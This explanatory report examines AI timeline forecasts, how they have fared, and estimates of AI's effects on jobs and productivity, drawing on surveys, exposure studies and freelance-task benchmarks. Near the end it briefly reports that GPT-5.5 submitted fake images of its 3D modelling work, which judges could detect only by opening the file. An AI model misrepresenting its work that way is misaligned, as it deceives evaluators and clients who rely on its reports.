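Murphy and colleagues initially misreported one of LEAP's most quoted results. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, the scenario closest to what company leaders predict. The question actually asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of events. The institute asked it that way because it can count the panel's votes and pay people for accuracy, whereas nobody can settle objectively whether progress was rapid.

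The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17% to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should answer 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17%, or about 23%. Another expert who thinks the chance is 30%, and expects 70% and 3% of the panel to choose "rapid" in the two cases, should also answer about 23%. After readers pointed out the problem, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording so that the figure now refers to the expected share of panellists. But some respondents may have misread the question as the report's writers did, so the figure is a poor guide to how likely experts think rapid progress is. The AGI question in the eighth wave asked for a probability, but it was the probability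 of a vote.

### Forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms take predictions from anyone and let people update them. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Grace and colleagues report a median of 2039 as of 2023 and 2031 as of 2025. If all four figures refer to the same question, the date moved about two years later between 2025 and early 2026, after years of moving earlier.

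The platform needs a test that someone can check. Its best-known question on general AI requires a single system to pass a two-hour conversation test against judges who try to identify it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car, and reach set scores in knowledge and programming. A system could do all this and still be unable to replace most workers. Sarma and colleagues reasonably suspect that such narrow targets make platform dates earlier than survey dates. However, the model car requirement pushes the platform's dates later relative to LEAP's, because LEAP's definition excludes physical work.

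Markets that use real money have a different problem with distant dates. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents in 2026 and pays $1 in 2050 if AGI exists by then. At 4% interest, 40 cents in a savings account would grow to about $1.03 by 2050, so even a bettor who was certain of AGI would have no reason to buy the contract. The price can therefore stay too low for years. Few people trade such contracts, so someone with a stake in AI companies can also move the price cheaply.

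| Forecasters | Target | Year of 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | 2116 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050 if before 2100, about 2057 overall |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2047 if before 2100 |
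| Metaculus users, early 2026 (Sarma and colleagues) | The platform's own set of tests | About 2033 |

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

A survey with a 15% response rate can mislead if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The average among everyone the organisers contacted would be:

overall chance = 0.15 × (respondents' average) + 0.85 × (non-respondents' average)

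If respondents give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and researchers who didn't reply would have said 30%, the figure for everyone invited is 33%. Grace and colleagues tried to limit the risk that respondents would differ from those who didn't reply. They offered everyone $50, after a pilot study showed that payment raised the response rate, and revealed little about the topic in the invitation. AI Impacts found that most groups replied at similar rates, but authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee. Researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America, so a different mix of countries would shift the date.

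Selection is stronger when people volunteer their forecasts. Anyone can take the AI Futures Project's yearly online survey, and the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that earlier participants had fairly aggressive expectations about human-level AI. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts researchers who have published at least two precise forecasts. Someone who thinks the question is silly, or that such AI is a century away, has little reason to publish even one.

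Staff at AI companies are a selected group, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company trying to build it. Many also own shares, and predicting an early date can help their employer raise money and recruit. But they also see models and internal results that outsiders don't, so some of their optimism may come from better information. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart.

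LEAP provides a partial test of whether financial interest or inside knowledge strongly affects forecasts. If either did, industry staff should have differed clearly from the other experts, but Murphy and colleagues found only small differences, few of them statistically significant. However, only 57 of the 1,640 industry candidates on the institute's list completed a survey (3.5%), compared with 96 of 881 in policy (11%), and those with the most inside knowledge may have been the least free to answer. The panel's results are therefore better evidence about ordinary industry staff than about the executives whose predicted dates make the news.

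Forecasters with a stake in the outcome aren't necessarily wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that over the previous 18 months company leaders were only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters, who had no such stake, underestimated progress the most.

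## How earlier forecasts turned out

Once a forecast's date has passed, anyone can check it against what happened, regardless of what the forecaster stood to gain. A forecaster can be wrong about what machines will be able to do and still be right about jobs, so the two kinds of forecast should be judged separately.

### The first AI researchers

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early forecasts to their sources, dates the sentence to 1960, though many writers date it to 1965, when Simon reprinted it in a book. The deadline was therefore 1980. No machine came close by then, and none can do all human work in 2026.

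Simon predicted that people would still have jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, even after machines could do any work. His reason was comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it makes sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave people the work where it is smallest. Muehlhauser thinks these remaining jobs show that people exaggerate Simon's forecast, but they don't weaken his claim about ability, because he expected machines to be able to do those jobs too.

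Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, 40 years after his prediction.

The mathematician I. J. Good kept changing his forecast of when advanced AI would arrive. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he expected machines to be designing better machines within 16 years, by 1978. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 24 years, around 1994, give or take ten years.

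The best-known early forecast, which may not be genuine, comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article (Darrach, 1970). It quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic. No such machine had been built by either deadline, 1978 or 1985.

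Minsky denied making the forecast quoted in Darrach's article, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Muehlhauser lists several clear errors in the article, including the name "Ronald Turing" for Alan Turing. Darrach also reported that Minsky and a colleague had just begun a two-year attempt to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, which fits poorly with expecting a machine to be reading Shakespeare by 1978. The forecast failed, but it should not count against Minsky. His signed 1967 prediction that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation is better evidence that he was too optimistic.

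Ordinary researchers were more cautious than these quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. A majority therefore expected it by 2022. GPT-4, released the following year, scored only 27 on a scale where Hendrycks and colleagues set 100 as the level of a well-educated adult. Most respondents were too optimistic, though by much less than Simon.

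### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the old joke that human-level AI is always 20 years away. Their database held 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%).

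They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives. They rejected it because only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that a column of their spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, but they read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. As a result, several people, including Ray Kurzweil, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still repeats the original finding.

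Armstrong recounted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups did differ, and those trying to build AGI were the most optimistic. Predictions also still cluster between 10 and 25 years ahead. If the 78% of predictions that fell within 75 years had been evenly spread, about 16% of all predictions would have fallen in that range. The actual share was more than twice that.

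The 95 predictions represent far fewer than 95 independent opinions. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of an edited version of the collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, and one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong and Sotala counted each survey as one prediction, regardless of how many people answered it.

Only 15 of the predictions had target dates that had passed by 2012. All 15 were wrong for the same reason, that human-level AI did not yet exist, so they are closer to one test than to 15 separate tests. Likewise, if human-level AI arrived in 2028, everyone who said "15 to 25 years" between 2003 and 2013 would have been right, including those who were only repeating the field's usual estimate.

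### Recent forecasts of ability

Some later forecasts instead underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Experts predicted 2030 and superforecasters predicted 2035, according to Gizmodo. A Google system won gold in July 2025.

Elon Musk has repeatedly forecast that AI will soon surpass humans. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", and noted that his forecasts are often premature. At Davos in January 2026, according to NDTV, he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be "no later than next year". In August he predicted superhuman AI in everything digital by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *AI Will Do Anything Digital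 At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End* (2026) takes this to include research, legal work and design. In September, according to Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* (2026), he gave the end of 2027 or 2028 for all fields.

| Musk's forecast | Target | Date | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 21 |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 11 to 23 |
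| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 |
| September 2026 | Better than people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | 15 to 27 |

Over 29 months, Musk's forecast date moved back by two to three years, so the predicted milestone is about as far off as it was at the start. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) marks the 2024 forecast as false and accuses Musk of quietly changing the year. Marcus is a long-standing critic who offered to bet Musk a million dollars on both the 2024 and the August 2026 forecasts. He does not mention that the August forecast, unlike the earlier one, excludes physical work.

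Musk never defined "smarter", so people can dispute any verdict on his forecasts. AI has solved mathematical problems that no person had solved, so on a narrow reading he could claim success. On the ordinary reading, AI would have to match the best people in every field. The 2024 forecast failed that test, since even in November 2026 none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees' work. The end-of-2026 forecast has less than four weeks left and will almost certainly fail too. Musk has since given later dates, which suggests he no longer expects it to come true.

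### Forecasts about jobs

In October 2014 the research firm Gartner predicted that a third of all jobs would be "converted to software, robots and smart machines" by 2025 (Barajas, 2014, *Smart robots will take over a third of jobs by 2025*). If this meant that a third of jobs would disappear without replacement, it was plainly wrong, since US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026. If new jobs could replace the converted ones, the forecast is harder to check. A third of jobs over 11 years is about 3% a year, which ordinary turnover could hide unless someone recorded why each job ended. Even so, the forecast is very unlikely to have come true, since even Amodei thought in January 2026 that AI was probably not yet displacing workers. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's better-known 2013 estimate of jobs at risk had no firm deadline to check it against.

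Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would have "displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of these, 48% said yes and 52% said no. The experts had volunteered, so they did not represent any wider group. Nobody counts the jobs that AI creates and destroys, but low unemployment makes "no" the more likely answer. As a group, the experts did about as well as chance. The journalist John Markoff complained that the question left out the answer he thought correct, "too hard to predict".

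The experts' votes were fairly evenly split, but most of them agreed about the technology and disagreed only about the economy. Even those who answered "no" generally expected machines to have substantially taken over many existing jobs by 2025, but they thought people would have found new ones. That timeline now looks too fast as well. The most accurate forecasts came from a smaller group who thought ten years was too short for automation to spread far. One of them, Jari Arkko of Ericsson, pointed out that progress had been slow but steady since the 1960s.

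In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than they were within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Software can now match radiologists at some narrow image-reading tasks, so he was partly right about ability. But hospitals still train and hire radiologists, who also decide which scans a patient needs, perform procedures and advise other doctors. Following his advice would have worsened existing shortages of radiologists. Hinton has since said he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images.

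Simon's forecasts about employment were much more accurate than his forecasts about machine ability. In a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books, he argued that "economic institutions, not technology" determine how many people have work, and noted that unemployment was below 4% after half a century of rapid technological change. Sixty years later, unemployment is only slightly higher. His income forecasts were less accurate. He projected average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, which implies growth of about 3.5% a year. Assuming he meant growth after inflation, that was too high, since US output per person grew at roughly 2%.

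Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that Simon's 1960 predictions about work had held up remarkably well. Simon had expected people to keep their lead in flexible problem-solving, using their senses and hands, and moving around on foot. Langlois added that building specialised machines would continue to make economic sense. General-purpose language models are evidence against this, and they also compete with people at flexible problem-solving, the first item on Simon's list. Simon was right about employment, but the machines he expected never arrived, so the record does not show whether he would have been right if they had.

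### The 2025 forecasting survey

Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts predict badly when they get no feedback, and nobody had ever seen human-level AI arrive. Forecasts for the next year avoid this problem. In an AI Digest survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how AI would perform during 2025, and Epoch AI published the results. Most respondents with AI experience had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. As a group, they expected it far sooner than the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed.

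The fifth column below compares the change that happened with the change the median respondent predicted:

(result − starting value) / (forecast − starting value)

A figure above 100% means respondents' forecasts were too low. Respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. The last column gives the share of these intervals that did contain it.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual change as share of forecast change | 80% intervals that held |
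|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, where 1 is the human experts' score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% | 77% |
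| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of respondents' intervals contained the actual result, almost exactly the share that should have. On revenue and public concern, the average was 65%, so respondents were overconfident. Fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals.

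The benchmark forecasts were good, but the close match on FrontierMath overstates their accuracy. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% too low and the median afterwards was about 10% too high, so the errors largely cancelled out.

The revenue forecast was the most surprising miss, because these optimists expected too little. The survey's starting figure was partly out of date, which explains only some of the gap. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, but many respondents assumed it would grow threefold at most, which would have taken it from a corrected $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion.

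Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. OpenAI raised the ratings in all three areas it kept. The median probabilities had been 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make weapons such as biological ones. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to prove much.

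Predicting a year's rise in benchmark scores accurately evidently does little to settle when HLMI will arrive. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030, the survey's median date, predicted the benchmarks at least as well as those who expected it sooner, with no statistically significant difference. This undercuts the naive reading noted by the AI Futures Project, that the world is on track for HLMI in 2030 because respondents were about right on benchmarks.

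A second round, which closed on 25 January 2026, covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its questions run to the end of the year, so it has no final scores yet.

### Ability and employment compared

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon (1957), computer chess champion | 1967 | 1997 | Expected 30 years too soon |
| Simon (1960), machines able to do any work | 1980 | Not by 2026 | Expected at least 46 years too soon |
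| Attributed to Minsky (1970), average human intelligence | 1973–78 | Not by then | Expected too soon |
| Experts (2022), Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2030 | 2025 | Expected 5 years too late |
| Superforecasters (2022), the same | 2035 | 2025 | Expected 10 years too late |
| Musk (2024), smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | Not by then | Expected too soon |
| Gartner (2014), a third of jobs converted | 2025 | Almost certainly not | Expected too much job loss |
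| Pew's 48% (2014), more jobs displaced than created | 2025 | Probably not | Expected too much job loss |
| Hinton (2016), no need to train radiologists | 2021–26 | Hospitals still need them | Expected too much job loss |

Forecasts of AI's abilities have erred in both directions, depending largely on what was being predicted. People expected machines that could do everything far too soon, while recent forecasters have more often underestimated progress on specific, measurable tasks. The three forecasts of job loss were all too high. Since about 2022, AI seems to have typically passed tests sooner than expected and replaced workers later. Not all economic effects have been slower than expected, however. AI companies' sales grew faster than forecast.

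Three job forecasts are a small sample. If each error were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. They are also not fully independent, since Gartner's and Pew's cover the same year and much the same economy. Writers also tend to repeat the forecasts that failed most spectacularly. Muehlhauser quotes a correct forecast that few people cite, in which the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future".

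The job forecasts also failed for different reasons. Gartner's forecast depended on machines that did not exist for most of the period, so we can learn little from its failure about how capable AI would affect employment. Hinton's forecast is more informative because radiologists kept their jobs even as software became good at part of their work. Amodei's forecast for entry-level office jobs, which has until 2030 to come true, assumes far more capable AI than existed at either earlier deadline.

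## From ability to tasks and jobs

A forecast of job losses needs a rule for translating what AI can do into how many jobs it affects. Experts disagree about this step more than about the technology. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of economists and other experts, disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve.

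### Occupations, jobs and tasks

Most estimates start from exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it that way. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gave the best-known figure, which predates today's language models: 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to hand-label the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They labelled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.

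A statistical program then extended the labels to all 702 occupations in the study. It used nine ratings from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, for things that machines found hard, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. The program combined an occupation's ratings into a score, f, and converted the score into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Frey and Osborne classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and these employed 47% of workers. When they gave the program half of their labels, it predicted the other half well, which shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern but not that they were right. They gave no firm date ("perhaps a decade or two") and did not try to forecast how many jobs would disappear.

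Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from the same probabilities but found that only 9% of American workers had a probability of automation of 70% or more. They used the OECD's adult skills survey, which also asks people what they do at work. They estimated how the probabilities varied with the tasks and other characteristics that American workers reported, then calculated a separate probability for each worker. The average share across 21 countries was also 9%.

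People with the same job title often do different work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of those clerks do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92% chance, but only 4% of those salespeople work with neither.

Part of the drop from 47% to 9% is probably a by-product of the method. Predictions from a regression cluster closer to the average than the data behind them, so fewer workers end up above 70%. The cut-off also matters, because a worker at 69% counts as safe. A later OECD study of 32 countries put 14% of jobs above the 70% line and another 32% in the band below it, according to the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018). Together, the two bands cover 46% of jobs, close to Frey and Osborne's 47% for the United States.

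The choice of unit alone can change the estimate of how much work is at risk. Suppose that eight of a firm's ten bookkeepers spend 70% of their hours on ledgers that software could keep and the rest with clients, while the other two only keep ledgers. An estimate based on the occupation's usual description would put all ten jobs at risk. Counting only the jobs that software could do completely would put two at risk, and counting hours would put 76% of the bookkeeping hours at risk.

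Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks for language models. They count a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. Human raters and GPT-4 separately sorted the work in O\*NET into tasks with no exposure, tasks exposed to a model alone (E1), and tasks exposed only once someone builds extra software around the model (E2). The share of exposed tasks then depends on how much weight E2 gets:

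exposure = E1 + w × E2

By the human ratings, 15% of tasks are exposed to a model alone (w = 0), and 47% are exposed if tasks that need extra software count fully (w = 1). The second figure is 56% by GPT-4's ratings. The share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed varies even more with w, from 3% when w is 0 to 19% when w is one half and 49% when w is 1.

The raters knew language models well, but most did not work in the occupations they judged. Eloundou and colleagues also warn that a list of tasks may omit unstated skills that a job requires, which would invalidate much of their analysis. A task counts as exposed even if AI only speeds it up, so none of these figures measures replacement.

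The newer ratings also changed which workers seem to be at risk. Frey and Osborne found the highest risk in low-wage occupations, whereas Eloundou and colleagues found more exposure in better-paid ones. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) also covers robots, and estimates that they and language models together could do about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time.

| Study | Unit | Test | Share affected |
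|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Occupations | Over 70% chance that machines could do the occupation | 47% of US jobs |
| Arntz and colleagues | Individual jobs | At least 70% chance, given the worker's own tasks | 9% of US jobs |
| Eloundou and colleagues, model alone | Tasks | Time at least halved | 15% of tasks |
| Eloundou and colleagues, with added software | Tasks | Time at least halved | 47–56% of tasks |
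| Anthropic | Tasks, by working time | Exposed to a language model or a robot | About 80% of tasks |

### From exposure to productivity

An exposed task may still be cheaper to leave to a person. The economist Daron Acemoglu allowed for this in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which he first circulated in 2024. He estimated the effect on total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

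productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating within ten years × average cost saving

He took the exposed share, about 20%, from Eloundou and colleagues, and multiplied it by an estimate that automation would pay for 23% of exposed tasks. AI would therefore affect about 4.6% of tasks within ten years. Karger and colleagues give his result as around 0.07 percentage points a year, or 0.7% over a decade, which implies an average saving of about 15%:

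0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

The 20% figure is out of date. If language models and robots together could do 80% of work, and robots could do 34%, then language models could do at least 46%. Some of the increase comes from a broader definition, since Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 estimate was already 47% when it included tasks that needed extra software. But developers have since built much of that software, so those tasks should now be counted.

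The 23% figure never closely fit language models, because it comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, which a firm often has to adapt to each task. A language model can do many tasks with little adaptation, so automation should be profitable more often. The 15% saving is for tools that help a worker. An AI system that finishes the work alone could save much more, or very little if it often fails.

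| Exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% (Acemoglu) |
| 46% | 23% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 46% | 50% | 15% | 3.5% |
| 46% | 50% | 30% | 6.9% |

Of the figures in the lower rows, only the 46% for exposure is based on newer evidence. The 50% and 30% are illustrations, though neither is far-fetched. Together, the three figures give a result ten times Acemoglu's.

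Economists who choose other inputs also get widely varying results. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to newer studies and estimates a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same exposure data as Acemoglu but estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, as Karger and colleagues report. That is 7 to 19 times his figure, and the whole difference comes from their assumptions after the exposure step.

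*Contra Acemoglu on AI* makes a more basic objection, that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. Faster research is an obvious candidate. If AI helps people invent better products and methods, productivity can rise even in tasks that AI never touches, and Acemoglu's formula has no term for that. His estimate is therefore best read as the gain from doing existing tasks more cheaply. It also doesn't show how the number of jobs would change, because a firm can use higher productivity either to cut staff or to produce more.

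### Goldman Sachs's estimate of displacement

The investment bank Goldman Sachs has estimated how many workers AI's productivity gains would displace. In August 2025 its economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimated that widespread use of AI would displace 6–7% of US workers, with a range of 3–14%. By June 2026 Briggs had raised the figure to about 9%, or 15 million people over a decade (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In an October note he kept 9% as the upper figure and added that slower hiring could lower employment by another 3%.

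Each of these estimates assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, so the increase must come from the share of workers displaced per percentage point of productivity gain. That share was a little over 0.4% in the 2025 estimate and 0.6% in the October 2026 estimate. At the newer rate, Acemoglu's productivity gain of 0.7% would displace only about 0.4% of workers. The two measures of productivity differ somewhat, but most of the difference between mild and alarming forecasts comes from the assumed gain.

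A displaced worker may also find another job. Briggs at first described the 15 million as people who would be "reallocated to new positions".

Briggs's most useful finding is that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew but fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. It did not recover afterwards. He also found that in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for every percentage point that national unemployment rose. A recession that raised unemployment by three points would therefore have reduced employment in such an occupation by about an extra 12%.

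Other Goldman economists have suggested that this happens because companies use recessions to restructure and lay off their less productive workers. Moving work abroad could produce the same pattern, and four recessions are a small sample. But the jobs did not return, which is evidence against a purely temporary loss of customers as the cause.

The same number of job losses hurts workers much more when many come at once. If 9% of workers lost their jobs evenly over ten years and each needed six months to find another, unemployment would be about 0.45 percentage points higher at any time. If a third of them lost their jobs in one bad year and each needed a year to find work, it would be about 3 points higher. Briggs's finding also means that low unemployment during an expansion is weak evidence that AI will displace few people later.

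### Tests on paid work

Exposure ratings are people's opinions about what AI could do. Researchers have also given AI systems paid work and had people judge the results.

OpenAI's GDPval test consists of self-contained professional tasks with detailed instructions. Human raters compare a model's work with a professional's. In 2025 they preferred the work of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.1, in 47% of cases, according to Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree*.

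The best AI system succeeded 2.5% of the time in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025), which tests AI on 240 whole projects assembled from past work bought from freelancers. The projects include animations, building plans, games and data analysis, and each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. Three people judge each AI result, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's. The judges agreed 94% of the time.

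| Date | Best system | Projects that a client would accept |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November score comes from Anthropic's comparison, which Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. Fable 5.2 scored far higher than the next models, Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (20.8%). The best score doubled about every three months, but two more doublings would take it past 100%, so that pace can't continue much longer.

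Better models explain only part of the rise. By July the testers were giving each AI agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. An employer could provide the same support, so the higher scores are fair, but they overstate how much the models themselves improved.

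The large gap between the two tests in 2025 came mostly from differences in their tasks. Many GDPval tasks involve writing, searching the web or administration, which language models do well. The freelance projects include much more design, video and 3D modelling, and their briefs are less detailed. A whole project also gives an AI system more chances to fail. If a project has five parts and a model does each part acceptably 47% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be acceptable only 2.3% of the time. If its rate on each part rose to 84%, the rate for whole projects would rise to about 42%. Real projects are messier than this example, but it helps explain how scores could stay near zero and then rise so fast.

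The failures in 2025 were often basic. Judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI systems' results, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The systems succeeded mostly at creative work, such as logos, advertisements and sound effects, which Frey and Osborne had expected to resist automation for a decade or two.

The freelance results also weaken the link between time horizons and jobs. METR's assumption that longer tasks are harder for AI holds for programming but not for the projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July results.

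Both percentages are shares of freelance projects, not of jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and the final set covers 23 of the 64 kinds of work on the freelance site Upwork. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those projects made up only 1.2% of the total price.

### What else a job requires

A firm can cut jobs without automating any job completely. If AI takes over 40% of the hours of ten people who do the same work, six people can do the rest, so the firm needs four fewer people unless it uses the spare time to produce more. Anthropic's head of economics found no occupation in which Claude can handle every task, but this is less reassuring for workers than it seems. However, the firm saves those hours only if it can separate the tasks AI does from the rest, and it often can't.

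Unreliable work is hard to separate because someone has to find the failures. Suppose a client tries AI first and pays a freelancer whenever the AI fails. This saves money if

chance of success × freelancer's price > cost of the AI attempt + cost of checking it

In July the testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. It had a 15.8% chance of success and the average price was $633, so the left side is $100, and a client who spent the full allowance would lose money even if checking were free. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, the left side is $261. With the same allowance and free checking, the client would save $111, or about 18% of the freelancer's price. That is close to Acemoglu's 15%, although the AI now finishes whole projects. A client who could tell in advance which projects suit AI would save far more.

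Checking work also takes effort, and AI can't yet do it well. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges, the judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold, 新智元 reports. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its work, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file.

Context is another obstacle. Employees know what a colleague decided last month, which files are out of date and what the boss really wants. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief contained everything the project required, so even in their test AI didn't have to find out much of this for itself. Epoch AI came closer to real working conditions by testing models on its staff's regular tasks, for which the models had to gather context and use the office's tools. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra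 led with an average of 65% of the available points. A person may still have to redo work that earns that score.

AI's reliability and use of context have both improved quickly, so its weaknesses in these areas may not protect jobs for long. Liability depends less on the technology. An auditor or a doctor answers for mistakes and can lose a licence. An AI system can do neither, so a firm that removes the person takes on the risk itself. Laws and professional rules also require a human decision in some cases. Arntz and colleagues list such legal and ethical hurdles among their reasons for not equating jobs at risk with jobs lost. Even with these hurdles, a firm may need only one person to sign off on work that ten people used to do.

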